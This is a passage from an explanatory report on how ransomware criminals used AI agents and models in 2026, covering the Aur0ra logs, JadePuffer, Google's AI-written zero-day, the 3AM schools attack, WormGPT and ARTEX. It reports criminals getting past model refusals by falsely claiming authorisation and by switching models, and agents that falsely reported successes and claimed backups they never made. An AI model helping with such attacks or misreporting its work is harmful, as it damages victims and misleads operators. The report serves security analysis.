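CloudSEK's total covers everything the affiliate did, with or without AI. Gambit counted ten organisations where the operator used an agent, and the seven in the Reuters report are probably those of the ten with a confirmed break-in. Sophos's three could all be among CloudSEK's four, since Sophos counted only victims where an agent had reached the domain. Markovic gives no Sophos total for networks entered.

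Adding the figures together would probably count many victims twice. UltraViolet Cyber, another security company, describes Gambit's ten as additional to CloudSEK's list, but according to Markovic, CloudSEK and Gambit apparently worked from the same exposed directory. They may not have examined exactly the same files, however, because Gambit's sessions end in late May (on May 21 or May 26, depending on the account), whereas CloudSEK found Cursor in use for planning in the final weeks of a record that runs until July.

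The best-supported reading is that one affiliate compromised more than twenty organisations in about three months and used an AI agent against roughly ten of them. The files do not show what happened in the rest of Aur0ra's attacks, and other affiliates may have used AI more, less or not at all. The Hacker News reported that a public tracker listed 33 victims of the group by the end of August.

The number of victims on the leak site is a poor measure of how many attacks succeeded. A victim may be missing because it paid, the attack failed, or the criminals had not yet listed it. In CloudSEK's data, the time from first recorded access to public listing ranged from about two weeks to a couple of months. Manufacturers were the largest group of victims, but the affiliate appears to have attacked whatever organisations it could access.

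### Existing skill and what AI adds to it

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, published a study of logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' computers. Its main finding is that what attackers gain from AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Beginners could build malicious tools that worked to some extent, but they had trouble improving or repairing them. Experienced attackers built much more capable systems.

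One of the beginners, who knew little about programming, used a model to write a basic tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. This person seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked television devices. When the tool malfunctioned, the operator couldn't fix it without the model, whose replies had begun to include objections as the purpose became clear. An experienced group used an agentic offensive framework that could take an intrusion from reconnaissance to lasting access without human input. It compromised several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

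The most instructive case in the study concerns bulk email. The operator knew a great deal about how email providers treat incoming messages but had little programming skill. AI built and ran the whole platform, and a substantial part of the sessions went to fixing problems the AI had introduced. The operator kept catching errors in its reports because they knew what believable delivery figures looked like. In this case, at least, much of the benefit of the operator's expertise came from noticing when the model was wrong. The criminals in the laboratory Sophos described needed the same ability when their agents reported near-universal success.

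None of Talos's detailed cases involves a ransomware attack, which limits their value for studying ransomware. Talos also judged people's skill partly from the same logs that recorded their results, so an attacker whose project went well may have looked more skilled for that reason. This is less of a problem in the email case, because the operator's questions showed what they knew about email and what they did not know about software.

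Talos's finding is also about how much attackers achieve, which is slightly different from uplift, or how much AI adds to what they could do before. A beginner who ends up with a faulty tool may have gained more than an expert who finishes a familiar job in half the time, though the expert is still likely to do more damage. Sophos argues that AI lowers the barrier to sophisticated attacks, which is compatible with Talos's result if AI lets more people attempt intrusions while skilled people complete most of them. The Aur0ra files fit Talos's account well because the affiliate already had a working method and AI helped to apply it to more networks.

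Skill may matter less as models improve, because an operator has fewer errors to catch. On AISI's Zero Energy range, OpenAI's Astra models received only a goal and planned the attack themselves. Another server that Gambit recovered suggests that some criminals are already leaving more of the attack to models. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a criminal who used open-source agent software to run almost the entire attack on each target. Between September 10 and 15, the operation launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees.

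This criminal stole payment cards and did not deploy ransomware. Sela had strong evidence for some of the break-ins, including the stolen data and malicious code still running on retailers' websites, but also relied on the agents' reports, which the Sophos case gives reason to doubt. In at least one attack, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. That matters little to a card thief, but it would leave a ransomware criminal with nothing to restore in exchange for payment. Ransomware criminals therefore have a practical reason to keep a person in charge of the last step.

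### Models that criminals had to persuade

These criminals mostly used restricted commercial models. The Aur0ra attacks ran on Cursor's own model and on models from Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. In the recovered logs, falsely claiming that the work was authorised often got a model to cooperate.

The safeguards therefore failed repeatedly. Gambit counted hundreds of malicious operations in the Aur0ra sessions, according to Reuters. The logs are a poor guide to how often safeguards fail overall, though, because a criminal who gave up after a refusal would have left little for investigators to find. Some refusals in Cisco Talos's collection held. In one case, a model refused to attack a live website with somebody else's exploit and asked for written authorisation.

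The cases also show what criminals could do while they still had to persuade the model. An unrestricted copy of the same model would have saved Aur0ra that effort but would not have been better at taking over networks. The commands that failed on the first attempt seem to have failed mostly for technical reasons, so the group was probably limited more by the model's ability than by its refusals. Ability would be much less of a limit with a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, and preventing attacks would depend more on refusals and other safeguards.

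One attacker in Talos's study used both a restricted and an uncensored model to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker spent a long time trying to talk the restricted model into helping, then switched to the uncensored one and got the work done quickly. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. This is a single person attacking a single kind of target, and the two models may also have differed in ability. Still, it is some evidence that refusals slow attackers down, but only until they have another model to use.

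Sophos found that Aur0ra also changed models, using Anthropic's almost exclusively at first and adding the others later, perhaps because the group had moved from building tools to breaking into networks. If refusals also played a part, stricter safeguards at one developer would have pushed some of the work to its competitors. A coding assistant that offers several developers' models makes such a switch easy. It may also mean that each developer has to rely on the assistant's maker to know who the customer is. Cursor and its owner, SpaceX, did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

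## Attacks in which AI use is inferred from the traces left behind

Aur0ra's chat logs became public only because an affiliate left them open to the internet. After most attacks, investigators can see only the programs the intruder ran on the victim's machines, the commands that reached them, and when those commands arrived. They don't have any conversation the criminal may have had with a model, so they have to infer AI use from the style, errors and timing of the programs and commands. Google, Sysdig and Bitdefender all did this in 2026, each with a different mix of evidence.

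### Style, errors and timing

Models tend to write code in a recognisable way. They explain each step in comments, as a textbook would, and label the output neatly, which a criminal writing a throwaway script rarely bothers to do. They also make characteristic mistakes, such as inventing a figure or using a setting that sounds right but contradicts the manual. These signs suggest that a model wrote the code, but the criminal could have had it written weeks earlier and carried out the attack by hand.

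Investigators can learn more about the attack itself from its timing. An ordinary automated program can send hundreds of commands a minute, but somebody has to prepare them in advance. A person can work out why a command failed and write a better one, but this takes a while. If an intruder repeatedly responds to errors with new code that fixes them, faster than a person could write it, a model is the most likely explanation. A person may still be approving each step, since that takes only a few seconds.

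Baciu, who investigated an attack on British schools for the security company Bitdefender, distinguishes attacks in which AI helped make the malware from "AI-operated" attacks, in which a model chooses the commands, reads the results and adjusts. The style of the malware is mainly evidence that AI helped make it, while the timing of the commands is mainly evidence that a model was choosing them.

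These traces can mislead investigators. Many honest programmers now publish code they wrote with AI, so a criminal who copies a script full of a model's comments may never have used a model. In the malware laboratory that Sophos examined, a program that followed a fixed list of steps could have been mistaken for an AI agent. Careful criminals can also hide their use of AI by deleting the comments before using the code.

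### The zero-day that Google attributed to AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several prominent criminals were planning a mass attack on users of a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. Their script bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication.

The script still needed a valid username and password, but ransomware criminals can buy stolen logins cheaply. A reliable way around the second check would have made many of them useful again.

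Google found explanatory notes throughout the attack script, like those in a programming course, along with detailed help menus and textbook formatting. The script also included an invented severity rating for the flaw. This is probably the strongest sign of AI use, because a criminal has little use for a rating in an attack script. There was also no official rating to copy, since nobody had reported the flaw. Google concluded with "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into an attack.

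The evidence that a model wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that it found the flaw. The comments and formatting are signs of who wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. As evidence that a model found it, Google points to the type of flaw. A programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Conventional testing tools look for crashes and mishandled input, so they tend to miss this kind of mistake, whereas a model can compare what a program does with what its author apparently intended. A model could plausibly have found the flaw, although people find logical mistakes too.

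News reports that day also differed on whether the criminals had used AI to discover the flaw. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* that Google had found evidence that they had. But CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reported that Google had not yet determined whether AI had discovered it.

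If the model found the flaw, it supplied a skill that most ransomware criminals lack, which is much more uplift than saving them some programming by writing the script. These criminals may already have had that skill, since John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told CyberScoop that they had a strong record of mass attacks.

Google did not believe the criminals had used its own Gemini, and thought they were unlikely to have used Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Google can search its records of Gemini use but has no such records for Mythos, although only a small group of trusted organisations had access to Mythos in May. Even if both were ruled out, the criminals could have used any other hosted model or any open-weight one.

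It's also unclear how well the exploit would have worked. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' implementation errors probably interfered with its use. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, and says its discovery may have prevented the attack. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals were trying to use AI for this purpose, but weaker evidence that they could have carried out a mass attack.

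Outsiders can check little of this because Google withheld the names of the tool and the group, and how it found the exploit. Hultquist thinks there are probably many more AI-developed zero-days in use. This is a reasonable guess, because an exploit without such conspicuous comments might have gone unnoticed. He told O'Brien that criminals have more to gain from AI's speed than spies do, because they are racing to steal data or launch ransomware before defenders stop them. According to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026), Google reported in November that attackers were using systems of several AI agents to speed up intrusions.

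### What the JadePuffer agent did

Google had a script but no completed attack to study. Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an attack in late June 2026 and called it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the attack as an extortion operation that a language model drove "end-to-end". JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the operator, though many reports use it for the AI agent.

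The agent entered an internet-facing server through a flaw in Langflow, a popular program for building AI applications. The American agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting more than a year earlier. The agent searched the server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to cloud and AI services, copied its database and explored connected systems.

The intended target was a separate database server that a company was using. The agent logged in, took over a service that stores settings for the company's software, and encrypted all 1,342 configuration records. It deleted the originals, left a ransom note in the database, and then began deleting entire databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 different pieces of code across the operation.

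Sysdig captured this code as it passed through the Langflow server. Clark refers to text "planted" there, which suggests that the server was a decoy for attackers, although he doesn't say so. If it was a decoy, only the database server belonged to a real victim.

Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a model ran the attack. The first is the style of the code, which contained a running commentary on its own purpose, including which databases would bring the best return.

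The second is how quickly the agent corrected its mistakes. At one point it created an administrator account for itself but could not log in. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Nineteen seconds after that, it deleted the account and recreated it by another method, and the next login worked. The agent also recovered from several unrelated errors, each time with a correction that suited the fault. A person could have had a replacement script ready for one such failure, but it's hard to see how anyone could have prepared for all of them.

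The third is that the agent responded to the planted text in a way that made sense only if something had understood it, and did so again in sessions weeks apart. This rules out a simple scanner, which would have ignored the text. A human intruder could have read it too, but the speed of the corrections makes a person unlikely.

The fourth reason is much weaker. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in developer guides, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Clark accepts that the operator may control that wallet and may have given the address to the agent.

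### The dispute over JadePuffer's autonomy

Constantin (2026) wrote in *The Next Web* article *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* that an agent had run the attack "with no human at the keyboard". WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* also describes the agent as acting without human intervention.

Clark himself described a larger human role. He told CyberScoop for *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation, and provided the servers for controlling the attack and receiving stolen data. The agent also had a working administrator login when it reached the database server. Sysdig's first report says nobody knows where this login came from. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, and ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* says a human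 found it.

The login gave the agent full control of the database on the main target from the start. The agent still had to take over the settings service and decide what to destroy, but the case doesn't show that it could have got into that server without the login.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks that much of the coverage overlooked the criminal. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he says that a human directed the model and looks like an amateur, because they neither made sure to keep the decryption key nor supplied a Bitcoin address. He worries that people will blame the AI and come to believe that such systems choose their own victims. His point about the key is sound, but his point about the address depends on the question that Clark left open.

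Clark and Walton are mostly answering different questions. Clark's evidence is about who wrote the commands during the attack, and it strongly suggests that a model did. Walton is asking who started the attack and is responsible for it, and that was a person. "End-to-end" is too strong for an operation in which a person supplied the victim, the servers and probably the login. But Walton's word "directed" could also mislead readers into thinking that someone guided each step.

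Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or setup, so it is unclear how much the agent decided for itself. The operator may have written a detailed plan or only a single sentence. The New York University prototype, for example, also ran without anyone at the keyboard, but its designers had fixed the order of its tasks in advance.

### A ransom that could buy nothing back

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. According to Clark, the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying the ransom. The agent wrote in its comments that it had backed up some of the data to another server before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

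A victim would not necessarily have known that before paying, so the operator could still have made money, at least until word got around.

In the case Clark describes, an apparently unskilled operator destroyed a company's data through old flaws, default passwords and a login from an unknown source. None of the techniques was new. The case does not fully support Clark's conclusion that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent", because the operator would have needed at least a stored key and a payment address they controlled to earn reliable income. The lower skill requirement still increases the risk to owners of neglected servers, who suffer the same damage whether or not the attacker gets paid.

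### JadePuffer's return in July

The same Langflow server was attacked again in July, after Sysdig had published its findings, very probably by the same operator. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the new ransom note gave the same email address as the first, and that the attack came from the same internet address. Anyone could have copied the email address from Sysdig's report by then, but an impostor would have had little reason to direct victims to someone else.

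This time the agent tried to deploy a purpose-built ransomware program, which Sysdig calls Encforge. Like conventional ransomware, Encforge encrypts its file-encryption key with a public key, and the attacker holds the matching private key, so the attacker could in principle restore a paying victim's files. Encforge cannot steal data, so the threat depends entirely on the encryption.

Encforge looks for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models and the data used to train them. Clark estimates rebuilding a company's customised model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. Victims who keep backups can restore a model like any other file, though they would lose any work done since the last backup.

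The agent could not deploy the program directly, so it wrote and revised a series of scripts and had a complete version in less than five and a half minutes. This resembles its behaviour in June and is further evidence that a model was writing code during the attack.

The evidence that a model wrote Encforge itself is much weaker. Clark considers the program's built-in descriptions of what it does typical of AI agents, but human programmers routinely include help text too. The operator could have written the program, bought it or had a model write it. In any case, someone had apparently learned from the first attempt or found better tools, so Walton's description of an amateur may already have been out of date two weeks after he gave it.

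### The timing of the 3AM attack on British schools

In September 2026, an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into a school in the UK and spread to other schools in the same group. The schools kept separate systems for managing accounts and computers, and the intruder linked them so that accounts from one would work in another. Apart from the ransomware and a few public tools, the intruder used only software already on the schools' machines.

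Baciu found some of the usual signs of a model in the intruder's commands, including neatly labelled output and numbered revisions of the same script. One request to the schools' backup software contradicted its maker's documentation, a mistake typical of somebody, or something, writing from memory. But the more interesting evidence is the rhythm of the attack. On September 13, a command failed to do what the intruder wanted, and three more attempts followed:

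| Attempt | Time since the previous attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 41 seconds | None |
| Third | 49 seconds | One small part of the command |
| Fourth | 47 seconds | A complete rewrite for a different tool |

The intruder took about as long to rewrite a command for a different tool as to change one part of it, whereas a person needs longer for the rewrite. Baciu found the same pattern in nine retries, each of which came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, however much the intruder had changed. The intruder took minutes to move on to a new task. Just before the sequence in the table, for example, the intruder sent simpler commands two to sixteen minutes apart.

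In Baciu's explanation, a person read the results and chose each new task, while a model handled the retries. A model can write a short script in seconds, so most of each delay would come from running the command and returning the result. That need not take longer for a large change than for a small one. In the recovered Aur0ra logs, people set goals and agents worked through the errors, which makes this division of work more believable.

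Nine retries are not many, however, and they have at least two other possible explanations. The affiliate could have been pasting in prepared scripts, since a long script takes no longer to paste than a short one. That would explain the even timing, but not why a prepared script would repeat the previous one unchanged. The affiliate could also have been copying each error into an ordinary chatbot and pasting back the answer, which Baciu says he cannot rule out. A delay of 40 seconds or more would fit this explanation quite well. JadePuffer's agent needed only 31 seconds to test two theories and write a correction, although a slow connection or a slow model could also explain why the affiliate took longer.

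If the affiliate was copying commands from a chatbot, Baciu would be right that a model wrote them but wrong that it was running them itself in a loop. An agent that runs its own commands could attack many schools at once, whereas someone copying and pasting has to attend to each one.

Retry times from intruders known to be working without AI would be a good test of the argument, because some experienced people may be faster and more regular than investigators expect. It would also help if analysts sorted commands into retries and new tasks without seeing the times. A long pause can make a command look like a new task, so the gap between the two groups could partly reflect how the analysts sorted them.

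Baciu also suggests that linking the schools' systems suits a model because the work is repetitive and each error message helps identify the next correction, though he calls this an interpretation, not a finding. Such links are rare in normal administration, so schools can easily set an alarm for new ones, whether a person or a model creates them.

### Which inference is strongest

The evidence of AI use is strongest in the JadePuffer case. The comments, the quick and fitting corrections, and the response to the planted text could each be explained without AI, but it's difficult to find one such explanation that covers all of them. The agent also behaved similarly when it returned. Sysdig published the times and much of the code, so other specialists can judge the argument, although they have to trust that Sysdig's records are complete.

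Google's conclusion that a model helped write the zero-day script is also convincing, mainly because of the invented severity rating. Its conclusion about the discovery of the vulnerability is much less certain. The 3AM case has the least evidence that a model ran any part of the attack by itself, though a model more likely than not wrote at least some of the commands.

All three companies sell security products and benefit from attention to new threats, so their use of words such as "first" warrants caution. Google and Sysdig both used that word prominently. Baciu claims only that this was the first case of its kind Bitdefender had investigated, and he lists what his team could not establish.

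### Why the traces cannot reveal an unrestricted model

None of these investigations identified the model. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models in the JadePuffer attack, and mentions that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. The agent could have used those services, or the operator could have sold access to them, but the stolen keys don't establish which model was running the agent. Bitdefender could not tell whether the 3AM affiliate's model ran on a private machine or on a developer's servers.

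Knowing which model a criminal used would not show whether it was unrestricted, because the same model can be restricted for one criminal but not for another.

The traces on a victim's machines may not show whether the criminal used an unrestricted model, because refusals happen in the conversation with the model, before any code reaches the victim. If a model refuses four times and agrees on the fifth, only the fifth answer reaches the victim's machines, and it can be identical to the answer an unrestricted model would have given at once. In the 3AM attack, some of the long pauses between tasks could have been spent persuading a model to cooperate, but they could equally have been spent reading results or taking a break.

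The seriousness of a crime doesn't reliably show that the model was unrestricted either. The models used in GTG-2002's extortion campaign and the Aur0ra attacks mostly had their safeguards on. Much of what the intruders did in 2026 would also have looked fairly ordinary one request at a time, since administrators link two schools' account systems and testers look for flaws in login pages as part of their normal work. Encrypting and deleting a company's databases, as JadePuffer did, would have been harder to disguise, and the agent's open commentary on which databases were worth most suggests that the model was not refusing. But a successful jailbreak would explain this as well as a lack of safeguards would.

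If the criminals used a hosted model, its developer may be able to confirm this by searching its records for the same code at the same times. Those records would also contain any refusals.

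## The unrestricted models and attack tools criminals can obtain

Attacks rarely leave evidence of whether the criminal used an unrestricted model, so researchers have also looked at what sellers offer and what anyone can download. Criminals can get models that refuse very little and access to some highly capable models, but no published evidence shows a criminal with a model that is both unrestricted and as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

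### Models sold to criminals

WormGPT, the best-known name in this market, first appeared in July 2023. Its maker reportedly built it on GPT-J, a small open model, and claimed to have trained it further on malware and similar material. The maker shut it down after heavy press coverage, and other sellers took over the name. Unit 42 examined one successor, WormGPT 4, which went on sale in September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for permanent access.

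The sellers don't disclose what model they use. They may have altered an open-weight model, or they may be passing requests to somebody else's hosted model using a jailbreak that still works. If they depend on a hosted model, as the toolkit that Google investigated did, its developer can find their account and close it, but no developer can cut off sellers who run an altered model on their own machines.

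WormGPT 4 produced a basic working script and a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline when Unit 42 asked it for ransomware. A free tool that Unit 42 tested also wrote a ransom note, along with simple code for other parts of an attack. Unit 42 concludes that these tools let even novices deploy a complete ransomware operation, but its tests do not establish this. It asked for separate pieces of an attack and got pieces most of which criminals could already buy or copy. It did not have either tool take control of a network.

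The audience for these products also looked small. WormGPT 4's messaging channel had 571 subscribers, and the maker of the free tool claimed just over 500 registered users. Some of them were presumably researchers.

WormGPT 4's price suggests that subscribers don't get a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median attack on the Zero Energy range cost $168 in model usage. WormGPT 4's sellers advertise unlimited use for $50 a month. If they supplied a model like Astra, they would lose money on a customer who ran even one such attack a month, unless somebody else was paying for the model.

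### Advertisements, scams and stolen accounts

Criminals often use AI services that somebody else pays for. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports on Halcyon's analysis of underground advertising. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, searched messaging channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets, and counted 1,486 posts about AI tools in February 2026, up from 38 in December 2025. The largest and cheapest category was jailbroken or stolen access to mainstream AI services.

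The 39-fold rise in two months is a rise in advertising. CSO Online also describes bots that automate criminals' sales and marketing, so a single seller can produce many posts. The count also covers much more than unrestricted models, including fake voices and video for defeating identity checks and systems for processing stolen data.

According to Halcyon, several operators sell services under the WormGPT name, and some of them take buyers' money and provide nothing. Rivals stole login details from one WormGPT service and posted them on the forum that had sold access to it. A criminal who uses such a service has to trust a stranger with a record of the crime, which may be one reason for capable groups to avoid these services.

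Resold access to a mainstream model sends the customer's requests through somebody else's account. The customer gets to use a capable model under a false identity but still has to get around the model's refusals. If the provider notices the abuse and closes the account, the reseller can move the customer to another one.

Many stolen AI accounts may be on sale because criminals value capable models enough to put up with the safeguards. Another possible reason is that criminals already steal logins in bulk and sell AI accounts along with the rest. The low price fits the second explanation better.

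### Models that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 off sale in June 2026 and bring it back with another classifier. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor their requests, block answers or close accounts. If somebody finds a new jailbreak, the developer can train a more resistant version, but criminals can keep using the old one.

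Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but once one person has done it, others can copy the result. If the top ransomware crews move to these copies, as SentinelLABS expects, AI providers will be unable to intervene.

Running a capable model privately still takes money and equipment. The New York University team used two data-centre graphics cards for a 120-billion-parameter model, and the strongest open-weight models are much larger. A criminal can rent the hardware, but the hosting company then has a customer record and can close the account. The company would not normally read the customer's prompts, though, so it is less likely than Anthropic or OpenAI to notice a crime.

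### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months. If that lag also applies to whole attacks, an open-weight model would have matched Claude Mythos Preview's April takeover of a small, weakly defended network at some point between August and October 2026. An open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of a hardened network between April and June 2027, which is consistent with the NCSC's forecast of "during 2027".

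These dates are only arithmetic, and AISI's caution about the recent jumps in ability applies to them too.

A lag of months can also mean a large gap in ability. As long as the leading models improve as quickly as they did between April and December 2026, a model five months behind may be far less useful against a well-defended company. But the gap doesn't protect a company with weak security once open-weight models can break into it, and most ransomware victims are more like that company than the well-defended one.

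### ARTEX and its removal

A model needs other software to carry out an attack. In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a framework for carrying out attacks with AI agents, as free open-source software. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator connects a hosted or private one and states a goal in ordinary language. The agents then pursue that goal, often against many targets at once.

The developer said ARTEX was for authorised security testing. The FBI's November 13 alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), traces malicious use to at least August. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) describes the first cases that security companies made public. In early October, CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions by an attacker who probably spoke Chinese and wanted money.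 According to the FBI, the attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Later that month, Microsoft linked ARTEX to a Chinese state-aligned group's attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' computers.

The FBI's alert says the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems, but a reprint six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says "attempted sign-ins" instead. Microsoft's account also refers to attempts, so the agents probably tried to enter more than 2,250 systems and likely succeeded with far fewer.

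The developer removed the code from GitHub on October 8, but other people already had copies. Somebody published an English translation the same day, and users had copied it more than 6,900 times by November 24. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer acknowledged the abuse but denied responsibility for it.

On December 5, the FBI returned to the subject in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. (The FBI uses "Super Intelligence" here to mean AI.) The FBI seems right about the shift, since the NCSC has named five other frameworks in use. If any one of these frameworks were suppressed, its users would probably switch to another.

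### Counting the consoles

Operators control ARTEX through a web page, called a console, and many leave theirs visible to the whole internet. Poireault reports a count of these consoles by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives another count, and The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives the largest, from the security company Intezer.

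| Counted by | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, reported by Poireault | Machines with a visible console, early November | 1,465 |
| Censys, reported by Poireault | Those left after setting aside two blocks of identical machines | About 815 |
| Check Point | Systems that had hosted ARTEX by early November | 2,557 |
| Check Point | Those live at the time of the study | 1,608 |
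| Intezer, reported by The Hacker News | Internet addresses that showed a console between June 1 and November 24 | 8,427 |
| Intezer, reported by The Hacker News | Consoles online in the last week of that period | About 4,200 |

Of Intezer's 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the developer had removed the code. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. The removal did not stop the spread, but it may not have caused the growth. CrowdStrike and Microsoft published their findings in the same month, which made many people aware of ARTEX.

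These figures don't show how many criminals use ARTEX, because many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. Intezer's method also counts a console twice if it moves to another address. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, which suggests that many people tried ARTEX briefly and gave up. But attackers often change servers, so some of these short-lived consoles may have belonged to them. The FBI points out that the counts leave out consoles behind firewalls or on private networks, which more careful attackers would probably use.

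Censys found other suspicious software on 155 of the same machines, about one in ten. This doesn't separate criminals from testers, because testers use much of the same software. The counts are good evidence that ARTEX is easy to get and that thousands of people may have tried it, but they can't show how many used it to commit a crime.

### Which models attackers connected to it

The FBI reports that Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's, were the most common on consoles that attackers controlled. It attributes this to the models' adequate ability, low cost, and few visible objections to work that the user presents as security testing. Attackers used cheap models whose ordinary restrictions gave them little trouble, so they did not need the most capable model available or one specially altered for crime.

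People can download DeepSeek's models or use them through a hosted service, so a model's name on a console does not show where the model was running. A hosted service may keep records. Some ARTEX users chose American models instead of DeepSeek's. CrowdStrike found that the attacker in South Korea had used Claude alongside ARTEX.

The NCSC says such attacks have become cheaper largely because of the availability of frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Censys found some evidence of reselling. On 43 of the ARTEX machines, about 3%, it found software for routing requests to AI models or reselling access to them. Such software also has legitimate uses, and a reseller's customers would not need to install it, so 43 is a poor measure of how many ARTEX users relied on resold access.

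Low costs let attackers tolerate more failures. Check Point found operators who set a goal and let agents pursue it with very little supervision. Poireault reports that these large-scale attacks cost only a few hundred dollars, although the agents still failed at times and reported successes that had not happened. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers in a China-based group's campaign used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. That success rate, below one in twenty, might satisfy an attacker whose agents work on many targets at once, though it would be too low for a human team that spent a week on each.

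The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. The published campaigns are weak evidence for this, because state-aligned or established groups carried out several of the largest. The Hacker News also notes that people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the cases documented so far.

The NCSC is more cautious. It says the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and the agents' tools do nothing a typical attacker could not already do. It still describes the frameworks as "an uplift in capability", because the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little. They also generate a lot of noticeable network activity, which helps defenders for now. But the FBI warns that some intrusions have gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, so an alert helps only if the company can respond quickly.

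These accounts mostly concern break-ins and data theft, which make up much of the work in data extortion. There is less evidence that criminals use such frameworks to encrypt a victim's systems.

### What holds criminals back

Restrictions on AI models are probably no longer the main obstacle for criminals who attack whichever companies have weak security. Aur0ra's affiliates persuaded commercial models to help, and many ARTEX users found cheap models that seldom needed much persuading. The models' limited ability causes more trouble, as the failed commands and false reports of success show. But attackers can make up for many failures by trying more targets, and the available models keep improving.

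Skill and organisation seem to limit criminals more than access to models and tools does. Somebody has to choose victims who can pay, notice when an agent's report is wrong, keep the means of restoring the files, negotiate, and launder the money. JadePuffer's operator, for example, could not have restored the first victim's records. Affiliates can get reliable encryption and a negotiating channel from ransomware suppliers, but it is harder to buy the judgement needed to supervise an agent, which the experienced attackers in Cisco Talos's study had.

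Restrictions may still stop more beginners than these cases suggest, because people who gave up after refusals left little for investigators to find.

Restrictions matter much more for attacks on well-defended companies and for finding zero-days. As far as anyone has shown publicly, the models that do this work best are hosted behind classifiers and access controls. A criminal can either use a weaker, unrestricted model or try to get around the safeguards on a stronger one. If open-weight models reach Astra's level in 2027, criminals will be able to get that level of ability without having to bypass a hosted model's safeguards. The remaining obstacles would be the criminals' own skill and organisation, the cost of running the model, and the victims' defences.

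## Surveys and official assessments of how common this is

Reports of individual attacks show that some criminals use AI, but not how many. An October 2026 survey by the security company Semperis appeared to provide a figure. According to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries and eight industries. It found that criminals had used AI in ransomware attacks on 84% of the victims surveyed, and 44% reported attacks that exploited their own AI systems.

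*Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which every respondent worked for an organisation that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. The survey therefore can't show how common ransomware is, only what respondents believe about the attacks on their organisations.

### What the 84% measures

The figure is a share of victims, although the CBS headline gives it as a share of attacks. The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks in the previous year. Suppose 100 organisations each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them noticed AI in just one. Then 84% of victims would report AI, but AI would have played a part in only 28% of the attacks.

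An affiliate who "used AI" could also have done anything from asking a chatbot to translate a ransom note to using AI agents to take over a whole network.

The larger problem is that victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Bitdefender's investigators had the timing of individual commands in the 3AM ransomware attack on British schools, but still could not rule out a person copying answers from a chatbot. If a criminal has a model sort the stolen files afterwards, the victim may find no evidence of it.

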